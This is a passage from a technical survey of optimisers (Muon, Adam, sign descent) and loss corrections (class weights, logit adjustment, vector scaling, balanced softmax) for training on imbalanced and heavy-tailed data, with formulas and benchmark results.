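2. Split the result into separate directions, $B = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$. This is the singular value decomposition. The $i$-th term changes the layer's response to inputs along $v_i$, and the singular value $s_i$ measures the strength of that change.
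3. Set every non-zero singular value to 1 and take the step $W \leftarrow W - \eta \sum_i u_i v_i^\top$.

The exact decomposition is slow, so Muon normally approximates it with about five rounds of matrix multiplication. With the exact decomposition and without the decaying sum, Muon is spectral descent. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (Huang, 2026) lists Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 among the large language models trained with Muon.

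### A model with one parameter per class

Kunstner and colleagues explain the effect of frequency with a deliberately simple model. Each class $k$ has its own parameter $w_k$, its own loss $\tfrac12 w_k^2$ and a frequency $\pi_k$. The average loss is $\sum_k \pi_k \tfrac12 w_k^2$, so gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ gives

$$w_k^{(t)} = (1 - \alpha\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}$$

With a step size of 10, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error on a frequent class, with frequency 0.1, by $1 - 10 \times 0.1 = 0$, so the class is fitted in one step. For a rare class, with frequency 0.0001, each step multiplies the error by 0.999, so the error takes about 693 steps to halve. A larger step size hardly helps, because above 20 the error on the frequent class grows at every step.

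The sign of $\pi_k w_k$ does not depend on $\pi_k$, so sign descent moves both parameters equally fast. With steps of 0.01 and a starting error of 1, it fits both classes in 100 steps. After that it may keep jumping back and forth across the minimum unless the step size shrinks.

The same formula implies that the average loss falls slowly under Zipf's law. If the step size is $1/\pi_1$, the error on class $k$ after $t$ steps is $(1-1/k)^t \approx e^{-t/k}$, so gradient descent has largely fitted the first $t$ classes. In the vocabulary of 50,608 tokens, the classes fitted after 100 steps make up about 45% of the text, rising to 66% after 1,000 steps and 86% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in steps adds about 20 percentage points.

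In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025), Kunstner and Bach derive scaling laws for a linear model that predicts each token from the one before it. With a vocabulary of $d$ tokens, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reduce the error to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its starting value grows as $d^{1-\varepsilon}$. For sign descent with a well-chosen step size, the number grows as $d^{1/2}$, so it scales better than gradient descent only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5. They estimate that sign descent is about 100 times faster for common vocabulary sizes. Their predictions closely matched training on web text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

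These models use a squared loss. For cross-entropy, Kunstner and colleagues analyse a case in which all examples of a class are identical and different classes have nothing in common. In continuous time, the loss on class $k$ falls as $1/(\pi_k t)$ under gradient descent, so a class 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on class frequency. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) finds a similar bottleneck for gradient descent in an even simpler language model, which ignores context and learns only how common each token is. Its guarantees for random batches contain noise terms that can hide the advantage of sign descent, though larger batches reduce them.

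### The tests on text and images

Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens by frequency and divided them into ten groups that each made up about 10% of the text. Adam lowered the loss in every group. With stochastic gradient descent, the loss on the rarest group was higher after 15,000 steps than at the start.

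Something else about text or this architecture could cause the gap, so they also created heavy-tailed image data. They started with MNIST, which has ten classes of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images each, and added 10,240 classes of five images each. To make the new classes, they copied digits, drew a small barcode in one corner, and labelled each copy by its combination of digit and barcode. Half of all images then belonged to rare classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. When the network trained on the barcoded images alone, with all classes equally rare, both optimisers reached negligible error within 200 steps, so the barcodes were not hard to learn in themselves.

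ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, gave a similar result. On a uniform subset with 10 images per class, the two optimisers performed about equally. On a subset of similar size with $1{,}300/k$ images in the $k$-th class, stochastic gradient descent fell behind on the rare classes. This happened with both a convolutional network and a transformer.

The gap appeared even when every step used the full dataset, so it does not require noise from small batches. Dividing the whole gradient by its length helped less than switching to sign descent. Unlike the per-class normalisation of the previous section, this division leaves the proportions between classes unchanged. Giving rare classes more weight also improved stochastic gradient descent, which supports the view that imbalance causes the gap. Weights of $1/\sqrt{\pi_k}$ helped consistently, but full weights of $1/\pi_k$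 did not help on some problems.

A conflict between majority and minority gradients cannot fully explain these results, since no single class is a majority here. Kunstner and colleagues also point to curvature. In a linear classifier that has begun to predict correctly, both the gradient and the curvature for class $k$'s weights are roughly proportional to $\pi_k$. The curvature of the most common class limits the step size to a value far too small for the other classes. Because the gradient and curvature scale together, dividing each entry of the update by the size of its gradient also roughly corrects for curvature. This relation between gradient and curvature holds only along the path that successful training takes. Kunstner and colleagues also expect other properties of text and of transformers to contribute to Adam's advantage.

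### When frequency does not matter

Heavy-tailed labels do not slow gradient descent if all inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, even within a class. A step that fits one example then barely changes the predictions for others, so how fast the model learns an example does not depend on how common its class is. If examples of a class share a direction, their gradients add up, and the model learns classes with more examples faster.

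Kunstner and colleagues showed this with random inputs and heavy-tailed labels. Gradient descent was slow on rare classes when they drew each input value from a bell curve centred on 1, which gave all inputs a common direction. The slowdown disappeared when they centred the curve on 0, which made the inputs almost perpendicular to one another. Language models are probably closer to the first case. A transformer's token vectors tend to point in similar directions, increasingly so in deeper layers, and the gap appeared even when Kunstner and colleagues trained only the last layer.

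### Time to leave the majority-dominated phase

One-parameter-per-class models need to know what the classes are. Lezane and colleagues ask how long different optimisers can stay in the majority-dominated phase when nobody has identified the minority. They describe a possible minority only by a number $\psi$, which limits the gradient of its loss $L_0$:

$$\|\nabla L_0(\theta)\| \le \psi\,(\|\theta\| + D)$$

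$D$ is a positive constant, and $\psi$ is roughly the minority's share of the data multiplied by how sharply its gradients change. The entry time is the first moment at which, for at least one possible minority of this size, a step would improve the minority's loss while worsening the majority's. That minority may not be the one the engineer cares about.

Under gradient descent, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the full gradient. Before the entry time, that length is at least $\psi D$, so the loss falls at a rate of at least $\psi^2D^2$. The loss can fall by at most $\Delta$, the gap between its starting value and its lowest possible value, so this phase can last no longer than $\Delta/(\psi^2D^2)$.

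Under sign descent, every parameter moves at a fixed speed, so the loss falls in proportion to the gradient rather than its square, which removes one factor of $\psi$ from the bound. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix, which makes the gradient shrink as $e^{-t}$ and leaves only a logarithm in the bound. It requires far too much computation for large networks but is a useful comparison.

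| Method | Upper bound on the entry time | Change in the bound when $\psi$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $\Delta/(\psi^2D^2)$ | 10,000 times as long |
| Sign descent | $\Delta/(\psi D M)$ | 100 times as long |
| Spectral descent | $\Delta/(\psi D R)$ | 100 times as long |
| Newton's method | $\log\big(\|\nabla L(\theta_0)\|/(\psi D)\big)$ | 4.6 units of time longer |

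$M$ is the average over time of the square root of the number of non-zero gradient entries, and $R$ is the same average for the number of non-zero singular values. The last column assumes that both stay the same. Clipping, which caps the length of the gradient, does not improve on gradient descent's bound.

Lezane and colleagues warn that comparing upper bounds does not prove that sign or spectral descent always enters earlier on the same problem. They give examples in which the first three bounds are tight up to a constant, but each uses a loss built for the purpose. For a fixed loss that curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere, they do prove that sign descent's entry time stays below a limit that does not depend on $\psi$, while gradient descent's grows without limit as $\psi$ approaches zero. Neural network losses do not generally have this shape.

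Continuous time also hides the effect of the learning rate $\eta$, since one unit of time takes $1/\eta$ steps. Lezane and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.05 for stochastic gradient descent and 0.001 for AdamW in their image and table experiments. One unit of time is therefore 20 steps of stochastic gradient descent but 1,000 steps of AdamW, so the bounds do not directly predict which optimiser will need fewer steps.

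In linear regression, entry times could be measured directly, with the same learning rate for both methods. The bounds suggest that the ratio of gradient descent's entry time to sign descent's should grow as $1/\psi$. It grew as $1/\psi^{0.90}$ on a dataset of superconductors, but only as $1/\psi^{0.37}$ on a dataset of songs. If the minority's weight falls by a factor of 100, the ratio therefore rises about 63-fold for the superconductors and 5.5-fold for the songs.

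For networks, they measured accuracy instead. The forest-cover task is to tell lodgepole pine from all other kinds of forest using map data. The two labels are balanced, but aspen, one of the other kinds, makes up only 1.6% of the examples. In the CIFAR-10 task, they removed most of the car images.

| Task | Group | Gradient descent | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover, average over training | Aspen | 51.40% | 63.93% | not tested |
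| Forest cover, average over training | All others | 88.25% | 90.99% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, average over iterations 1–30 | Cars | 86.04% | 91.82% | 96.48% |
| CIFAR-10, average over iterations 1–30 | All others | 92.92% | 95.45% | 98.39% |

Averaged over a period of training, AdamW's advantage over stochastic gradient descent was 12.5 percentage points on aspen and 2.7 on the rest. These averages measure speed, so AdamW sped up learning more on aspen than on the rest. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on both groups reached 99% after iteration 40.

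Lezane and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 test on WikiText-103 for 2,000 steps, with the rarest 5% of tokens as the minority. The majority loss fell steadily under all three optimisers. The minority loss rose and then fell under AdamW and Muon, but rose throughout under stochastic gradient descent. By step 2,000, the model trained with Muon had a lower loss on rare tokens than a fully pretrained model, but a higher loss on the majority. A longer run might reverse that trade-off.

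### How Muon treats rare facts

Adam and Muon both equalise the step, but they equalise different things. Suppose a gradient matrix contains a common fact with strength 0.1 and a rare fact with strength 0.0001. If each fact has its own weight, sign descent and Muon take the same step. Now suppose both facts use the same four weights, with the common fact along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and the rare one along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, for inputs and outputs alike:

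$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.05005 & 0.04995 \\ 0.04995 & 0.05005 \end{pmatrix}$$

All four entries are positive, so sign descent moves every weight by the same amount. That step lies entirely along the direction of the common fact and has no component along the rare one. Muon first separates the two directions, then gives each a strength of 1.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for a one-layer model that stores $K$ facts. They assume that the vectors representing different facts are at right angles and that each fact has one of two frequencies. Each fact always appears as the same input, so its repetitions add up and frequency still matters. Suppose 20% of the facts make up 80% of the data, and a single step is large enough to give the best-learned fact a probability close to 1. Under gradient descent, the probability of the worst-learned fact then shrinks almost as fast as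 $1/K$ as $K$ grows. Under Muon, it is nearly as high as that of the best-learned fact. Sign descent can match Muon if the facts use separate weights, but if they share weights, the lowest probability can shrink as $K^{-0.3}$.

One experiment used questions about more than 200,000 fictional people, whose frequency in the training data followed a power law. A language model with 160 million parameters learned almost perfectly about the people who appeared often, whichever of three optimisers was used. For people who appeared rarely, stochastic gradient descent performed poorly, Adam did better and Muon did best.

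On ordinary web text, a model of the same size reached a validation loss of 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam after 10,000 steps. Adam usually still trains the input embeddings and the output layer when Muon is used, so Muon's advantage must come from the layers in between. Wang and colleagues got a loss of 3.59 when they used Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the attention weights that carry content between tokens, and 3.89 when they used it only for the attention weights that determine which tokens the model attends to. Earlier research had linked the first set of weights to the storage of facts, so the results fit Wang and colleagues' explanation, though they do not show that rare facts account for the whole gain.

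*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) instead offers an explanation based on curvature. It measures how sharply the loss curves along each optimiser's steps, because sharp curvature cancels part of a step's progress. On artificial text, greater imbalance increased this curvature for both optimisers and widened Muon's advantage. The two accounts are compatible, because imbalance could produce both effects.

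### When equal steps are too strict

A direction with a small singular value may hold a rare fact, or it may be mostly noise. Muon gives it full strength either way. Per-class normalisation had a similar weakness in small batches. Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *HTMuon*, propose a compromise that raises each singular value to a power $p$ instead of setting it to 1:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta \sum_i s_i^{\,p}\, u_i v_i^\top$$

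With $p=0$ this is Muon, and with $p=1$ it is gradient descent with momentum. They mostly use $p = 0.125$, which shrinks a ratio of 1,000 to 1 between two singular values to about 2.4 to 1.

Part of their case is that Muon's fast, approximate version, which leaves the singular values slightly unequal, did better than the exact version in tests on two small language models. They then compared optimisers by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better).

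| Model size | AdamW | Muon | HTMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 31.85 | 28.80 | 27.88 |
| 135 million parameters | 23.33 | 22.23 | 21.25 |
| 350 million parameters | 16.96 | 16.81 | 16.79 |

The compromise clearly helped the two smaller models and made almost no difference to the largest. Muon's lead over AdamW also shrank, from 3.05 to 0.15, and Pang and colleagues cite other studies in which it shrinks as models and training runs grow. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so we can't tell from the table whether predictions of rare tokens improved or worsened.

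### Fitting rare classes and predicting new examples

Most of these results concern how fast a model fits its training data. The questions about fictional people, for example, test recall of facts that the model saw in training. The difference between fitting training data and predicting unseen data matters less for large language models, because they often see each text only once, and their loss on new training text is then close to their loss on unseen text. In the GPT-2 test of Kunstner and colleagues, the validation loss showed the same gap on rare tokens as the training loss. When a model sees a small dataset many times, faster fitting can mean only that it memorises the data sooner.

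Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, study the difference in a linear model with a squared loss. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud with its own average input, and these averages are at right angles. Let $w_c(t)$ be the strength with which the model has learned class $c$, $w_c^*$ its final value, $p_c$ the class frequency and $\sigma^2$ the noise in the inputs. If the average inputs have length 1,

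$$\text{gradient descent: } w_c(t) = w_c^*\left(1 - e^{-(p_c+\sigma^2)t}\right), \qquad \text{spectral descent: } w_c(t) = \min(t,\, w_c^*)$$

With class frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $\sigma^2 = 0.125$, spectral descent has learned all three classes to a strength of 0.6 by time 0.6. Gradient descent has by then reached 0.25 on the most common class and 0.11 on the rarest. Both methods eventually reach the same $w_c^*$, so in this model spectral descent predicts rare classes better only if training stops early.

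Tests on real data mostly agree. Vasudeva and colleagues trained image networks on versions of CIFAR with an imbalance ratio of 20. Muon gave higher test accuracy on the minority classes than momentum versions of normalised gradient descent and sign descent, especially early in training. Accuracy on the majority classes was similar. When trained on simple children's stories, Muon improved performance on rare tokens in held-out text faster than Adam and stochastic gradient descent did.

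Muon's advantage over Adam disappears for minority groups. Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on CelebA and on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are a spurious feature, and tuned each optimiser extensively. Muon had better worst-group accuracy than stochastic gradient descent on both datasets. Adam did slightly better than Muon on MultiNLI and about equally well on CelebA. This may be partly because Adam also affects how much a model relies on spurious features.

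Some theory supports a benefit of Muon beyond speed. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) analyses data in which broad categories contain finer ones, and compares optimisers at the same training loss instead of the same training time. In its model, Muon learns the different directions most evenly and reaches the largest margin. That result depends on the assumed structure of the data, and a larger margin does not guarantee better accuracy on a rare class.

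When the classes or groups were known, Vasudeva and colleagues found that weighting the loss in favour of the minority balanced learning more than switching the optimiser to Muon did. Muon's advantage is that it needs no group labels, so it can help with minorities that nobody has identified.

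## Why class weights lose their effect, and which corrections last

When the classes are known, reweighting has a simple statistical justification, which Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out. Multiply the loss on each example by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. The expected weighted loss then equals the expected loss in use:

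$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\;\ell\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell]$$

If the inputs within each class have the same distribution in both settings, the ratio depends only on the class. For balanced accuracy, it is proportional to $1/\pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the training data. In the earlier example of two bell-shaped classes, weighting by this ratio moves the ideal boundary back to the midpoint, as logit adjustment did.

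The weighted average is correct in expectation but noisy. With 990 majority examples of weight 1 and 10 minority examples of weight 99, it is about as noisy as a plain average over 40 examples, if losses vary equally within both classes. Kimura and Hino describe a common compromise of raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. Taking square roots reduces the noise to that of a plain average over about 600 examples, but the majority class again has more total weight than the minority class.

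The classical argument for class weights is strongest when a model is too simple to fit all the training data. Such a model must make some errors, and the class weights help determine which classes they fall in. An overparameterised model does not have to accept more training errors in one class to reduce them in another.

### Class weights fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that number had no clear relation to the weights. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, while networks that differed only in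 their random initialization agreed on 78%. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which raises agreement somewhat, but the class weights still had little lasting effect.

When most images of one class were removed, weighting the loss to compensate did not balance the predictions either. The weights also had little effect when 5% of the training labels were wrong, since the network could still fit those labels.

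The effect of class weights can take much longer to fade than an ordinary training run lasts. BERT, a pretrained language model, usually needs three or four epochs of fine-tuning, but on a paraphrase recognition task its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle under the most extreme weights. An engineer who stops after four epochs would still see a large effect.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved part of the class weights' effect, but dropout did not. In residual networks, class weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs, but only if the network used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard spread. Byrd and Lipton point out that L2 regularisation makes the effective class weighting awkward to control, because it depends on the size of a penalty that engineers normally choose for other reasons.

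### Why the end point does not depend on the weights

A one-dimensional data set shows the cause. Put 99 majority examples at $x=-1$ and one minority example at $x=+1$, and train the classifier $f(x) = ax+b$, which predicts the minority where $f$ is positive. Use the exponential loss, which cross-entropy closely resembles once a model classifies the examples confidently:

$$L = W_{\text{maj}}\,e^{-(a-b)} + W_{\text{min}}\,e^{-(a+b)}$$

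Here $W_{\text{maj}}$ and $W_{\text{min}}$ are the total weights of the two classes. For any given slope $a$, the best $b$ puts the boundary at

$$x^* = \frac{1}{2a}\log\frac{W_{\text{maj}}}{W_{\text{min}}}$$

Without class weights, the boundary is at 0.92 when $a=2.5$, very close to the minority example. Giving the minority a weight of 99 moves the boundary to 0. But a larger $a$ always lowers the loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing $a$. At $a=50$ the unweighted boundary is at 0.05, and as $a$ goes to infinity it approaches 0, the maximum-margin boundary, where the weighted boundary already is.

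This also explains the effect of L2 regularisation. If the penalty stops $a$ at 5, the boundary stays at 0.46 without class weights and at 0 with them. Dropout does not penalise large parameters, so it does not stop $a$ from growing. The effect of batch normalisation is harder to explain, because Byrd and Lipton found that networks trained with it still had large parameters in the final layer.

The result holds generally for linear classifiers. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives a short argument for it. Reweighting is equivalent to copying examples, and copies do not change the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, so oversampling has the same limit as ordinary training.

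The maximum-margin boundary can still be unfair to the minority. Suppose the majority is spread evenly over the interval from $-10$ to 0 and the minority over the interval from 0 to 10, so the true boundary is 0. On average, the nearest of 99 majority examples lies 0.1 from the true boundary, and the nearest of 9 minority examples lies 1 away. The classifier puts its boundary midway between these two examples, at 0.45, so it gets 4.5% of the minority wrong and none of the majority. Class weights cannot correct this, because they do not change where the nearest examples are.

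Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, bound how quickly a linear classifier approaches this limit. Up to a constant, the distance between its direction after $t$ steps and the maximum-margin direction is at most

$$\frac{\log n + D(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\,\log t}$$

where $\gamma^*$ is the largest possible margin, $M$ limits the size of the weights, and $D$ measures how far the weights $w$ are from an ideal set $p^*$ that is concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary. The weights change only the numerator. The denominator grows very slowly, and halving the bound after 1,000 steps takes a million steps. Class weights can therefore matter throughout any realistic run even though they do not affect the limit.

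Xu and colleagues also prove that the weights help determine the final solution when no linear boundary separates the data. The theory is less complete for neural networks. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that nobody has proved that gradient descent reaches the largest possible margin, even for two-layer linear networks.

### What weights do early in training

Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain the early benefit with a model that treats a network's features as free parameters. Each training example has its own feature vector, and a matrix $W$ of classifier weights turns the feature matrix $H$ into logits, $WH$. Training minimises the squared difference between $WH$ and $Z$, a matrix of labels centred so that each column sums to zero.

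The singular value decomposition splits $Z$ into separate distinctions between classes. With two common and two rare classes, where each common class has $R$ times as many examples as each rare one, the singular values are $\sqrt R$ for the difference between the common classes, $\sqrt{(R+1)/2}$ for common against rare, and 1 for the difference between the rare classes. From a very small initialization, gradient descent learns each distinction in a sudden jump, at a time inversely proportional to its singular value $\sigma$.

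Zhao and Thrampoulidis then weight each class by $1/\sqrt{\pi_k}$. For $R=100$, their formulas give these times:

| Distinction | Singular value | Time without weights | Time with square-root weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the common classes | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Common against rare | 7.1 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Between the rare classes | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without weights, the slowest distinction takes $\sqrt R$ times as long to learn as the fastest. With square-root weights, it takes at most 41% longer than the fastest, whatever the imbalance. Full weights of $1/\pi_k$ would overcorrect in this model, and at $R=100$ the network would learn to separate the rare classes ten times sooner than the common ones. This may be one reason square-root weights were more reliable in Kunstner and colleagues' tests.

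In the earlier test on four handwritten digits, the times came in the order the model predicts, but their ratios fit less well. At an imbalance of 10 to 1, the model predicts times in the ratio 1 : 1.3 : 3.2, while the network's were 1 : 3.8 : 4.6. The test used Adam and full weights, whereas the model assumes gradient descent and square-root weights. The choice of digits also mattered, because 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart than 2 and 3.

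Both versions of the model finish at $WH=Z$, the only logits with zero loss, because multiplying the loss terms by positive weights does not change where they are all zero. If weights are the only correction, training should therefore stop while they still have an effect, at a point chosen by balanced accuracy on held-out data.

### Adding a constant to each logit

The logit adjustment that Menon and colleagues apply after training predicts the class with the largest

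$$z_k - \tau\log\pi_k$$

where $z_k$ is the logit and $\tau$ is usually near 1. Suppose a model trained at 99 to 1 gives an image a 10% chance of belonging to the minority. Dividing each probability by the class frequency gives $0.10/0.01 = 10$ for the minority and $0.90/0.99 = 0.91$ for the majority. After rescaling, the minority has a probability of 92%.

Balanced softmax makes the correction during training. It computes the loss from

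$$q_k = \frac{\pi_k\,e^{z_k}}{\sum_j \pi_j\,e^{z_j}}$$

and then predicts from the plain logits $z_k$. The class frequencies already appear in the formula, so the logits need not represent them. If both logits start at zero, $q$ is 0.99 for the majority and 0.01 for the minority. A majority example then pushes its own logit up with a force of 0.01 and a minority example with a force of 0.99, compared with 0.5 each under ordinary softmax. With 99 times as many majority examples, the two classes exert equal total force at the first step.

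An added constant still fades if the model separates the data and its logits keep growing. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, prove this for linear classifiers. For two classes, let $m$ be the amount by which the correct logit exceeds the other, and $\iota$ the constant. Once $m$ is large,

$$\log\!\left(1+e^{\iota}e^{-m}\right) \approx e^{\iota}\,e^{-m}$$

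so the constant acts as a class weight of $e^\iota$ and leaves the maximum-margin limit unchanged. The correction after training weakens too. In the one-dimensional example, subtracting the log frequencies moves the boundary by $4.6/a$, which is 0.92 at $a=5$ but only 0.09 at $a=50$.

The same limit applies to the label-distribution-aware margin loss (LDAM). According to the summary of LDAM's theory in *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023), a class's margin should be inversely proportional to the fourth root of its frequency. At 99 to 1, the minority's margin would be about three times the majority's. But LDAM subtracts a constant from the correct class's logit, so it cannot maintain that ratio as the logits grow.

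### Multiplying each logit

A factor on the logits keeps its effect however large they become. Kini and colleagues combine factors, constants and weights in the vector-scaling loss:

$$\ell = -\,\omega_y \log \frac{e^{\Delta_y z_y + \iota_y}}{\sum_k e^{\Delta_k z_k + \iota_k}}$$

They prove that a linear classifier trained on two separable classes ends with a minority margin $\Delta_{\text{maj}}/\Delta_{\text{min}}$ times the majority margin. The weights $\omega$ and constants $\iota$ don't affect this result. With a majority example at $-1$, a minority example at $+1$ and a ratio of 3, the boundary ends at $-0.5$, which is 1.5 from the minority example and 0.5 from the majority example. In the example with evenly spread classes, a ratio of 10 would on average restore the true boundary at 0. The right ratio depends on how the examples lie near the boundary, so engineers have to tune it.

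These factors hurt the minority at the start of training. When all logits are zero, a factor of one third on the minority cuts its gradient to a third, at a time when the majority already dominates. The constants counteract this, which is why Kini and colleagues use both.

The losses were tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100. In the "gradual" versions, class sizes fall steadily from the most common class to the rarest. In the "step" versions, half the classes have the same small size. The figures are percent accuracy on a balanced test set.

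| Loss | CIFAR-10, gradual | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, gradual | CIFAR-100, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.9 | 62.7 | 38.8 | 39.5 |
| With inverse-frequency weights | 72.6 | 67.3 | 40.5 | 40.1 |
| LDAM | 73.4 | 66.6 | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| LDAM, class weights added late | 77.0 | 76.9 | 42.0 | 45.4 |
| Constants only (logit adjustment) | 80.8 | 78.2 | 42.9 | 45.7 |
| Factors only | 79.6 | 73.3 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
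| Constants and factors (vector scaling) | 80.8 | 79.1 | 43.5 | 46.5 |

Constants alone did better than factors alone in every column, although in theory only factors have a lasting effect. This is probably because training ended before the limit applied. In one run with factors only, the network had fitted 93% of the training images by epoch 200. Adding constants raised that to 97% and improved balanced accuracy, but by epoch 300 the two versions were nearly equal. The table somewhat overstates the performance of the last three losses, because Kini and colleagues tuned them on the same images they used for the final scores.

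The factors did better than the constants when training continued well past a perfect fit. On Waterbirds, with separate settings for each of the four groups, worst-group accuracy after 300 epochs was 75.4% with factors, 70.1% with constants and 68.1% with cross-entropy.

### A loss with a heavier tail

Wang and colleagues keep the class weights and change the loss. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as an example becomes easier, so a small shift of the boundary can cancel even a large weight. Their loss falls only as a power of the score $m$ in favour of the correct class:

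$$\ell(m) = \frac{1}{[m-(\beta-1)]^{\alpha}} \quad \text{for } m \ge \beta$$

Below $\beta$, the loss matches an ordinary one such as cross-entropy. On separable data, a linear classifier then converges to the direction that minimises $\sum_i w_i/m_i^{\alpha}$, so the direction depends on the weights $w_i$.

With $\alpha=1$ and examples at $-1$ and $+1$, the distances from the boundary to the two classes end in the ratio

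$$\frac{d_{\text{min}}}{d_{\text{maj}}} = \left(\frac{W_{\text{min}}}{W_{\text{maj}}}\right)^{1/3}$$

Without class weights, training on the 99-to-1 data puts the boundary at 0.64, which is worse for the minority class than the maximum-margin boundary. Giving the minority class a weight of 99 moves the boundary to 0. To make the minority's distance from the boundary three times the majority's, that weight must be multiplied by a further 27.

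The main theorem of Wang and colleagues also involves a cube. For two high-dimensional clusters with centres at right angles, the minority's weight should be about the cube of the imbalance ratio, or 1,000 when the ratio is 10 to 1. Under the theorem's conditions, the error on balanced test data can then approach zero as the data set and its dimension grow, while the maximum-margin classifier still gets at least one in eight examples wrong.

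They also trained networks past a perfect fit on a cats-and-dogs dataset with a 10 to 1 class imbalance and on a small sample of CelebA. With class weights, the new loss beat cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points. Raising the weights to a higher power helped further, but cubing them made training unstable, so these runs used exponents of 1.5 and 2. On cats and dogs, vector scaling did about 2 points better than the new loss, but only after a wide search over its settings. Within the published range, it reached just 58.6%.

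### Retraining the classifier on balanced data

Oversampling can harm the features a network learns, because it repeatedly shows the same few rare images in place of more varied common ones. Kang and colleagues (2020) therefore split training into two stages. They first train the whole network on the data as they are, then keep the features fixed and retrain only the final linear layer on batches with equal numbers from each class. They also propose $\tau$-normalisation, which shrinks the final-layer weights of common classes, which tend to be larger, without retraining. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods.

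The limits of reweighting also apply to the second stage. If the fixed features separate the training data perfectly, long retraining of a linear layer leads back to the maximum-margin boundary. If they don't, balanced batches affect the final solution, as in the classical argument. Retraining the last layer can also reduce reliance on spurious features, so it is also one of the methods for protecting minority groups.

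### Rare classes are underfitted too

Zhu and colleagues found that networks fit rare classes less well in training, and that accuracy on those classes then drops further on new images. Their main test used ImageNet-LT, a set of 115,846 photographs in 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 examples each. Rare classes have fewer than 20. After 200 epochs of ordinary training, ResNet-50 recognised 8.8% of test images from rare classes, and only about twice that share of the training images from those classes.

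This means the network was far from separating the training data, so the theorems about the maximum-margin limit did not yet apply. That helps explain why added constants still work on large benchmarks.

The network's average predictions point the same way. At an unregularised minimum of cross-entropy, the average probability a network gives each class on the training set equals that class's frequency. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, the average for rare classes was 72% below their frequency. A correction based on class counts alone may therefore be too weak. Zhu and colleagues strengthen it with an exponent $\beta$ on the class size $n_k$:

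$$q_k = \frac{n_k^{\beta}\,e^{z_k}}{\sum_j n_j^{\beta}\,e^{z_j}}$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives ordinary softmax, and $\beta=1$ gives balanced softmax. The formula is the same as Menon and colleagues' training loss with an adjustable $\tau$, but the explanation of why values above 1 can help on finite data is new.

These are results on ImageNet-LT, as the percentage of test images recognised. Medium classes have 20 to 100 training examples.

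| Method | Common | Medium | Rare | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 66.0 | 38.1 | 8.8 | 44.9 |
| Retrained classifier | 61.9 | 45.9 | 27.0 | 49.5 |
| $\tau$-normalisation | 60.2 | 46.8 | 31.4 | 49.9 |
| Logit adjustment after training | 61.4 | 47.6 | 28.2 | 50.3 |
| LDAM | 64.4 | 46.9 | 25.6 | 50.7 |
| Balanced softmax | 62.1 | 48.4 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Generalised balanced softmax | 61.1 | 49.2 | 32.9 | 51.6 |
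| Balanced softmax with ProCo | 66.4 | 54.8 | 37.2 | 56.9 |
| Generalised balanced softmax with ProCo | 65.3 | 55.4 | 41.3 | 57.3 |

The corrections differ by about 2 points overall, and each beats ordinary softmax by at least 4.6. ProCo, a form of contrastive learning, adds nearly 6 more. Contrastive learning trains a network to give images of the same class similar features. ProCo raises accuracy on both common and rare classes, so improving the features now helps more than improving the correction. Zhu and colleagues note that methods built on large vision-language models also still use a rebalancing loss for their classifiers.

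The ranking changes between data sets. On Places-LT, a set of scene photographs, LDAM reached 21.2%, below the 22.7% of ordinary softmax, while generalised balanced softmax reached 30.1%. Part of generalised balanced softmax's small lead over balanced softmax may come from $\beta$, which Zhu and colleagues set to 1.3 on Places-LT because that value gave the best test result.

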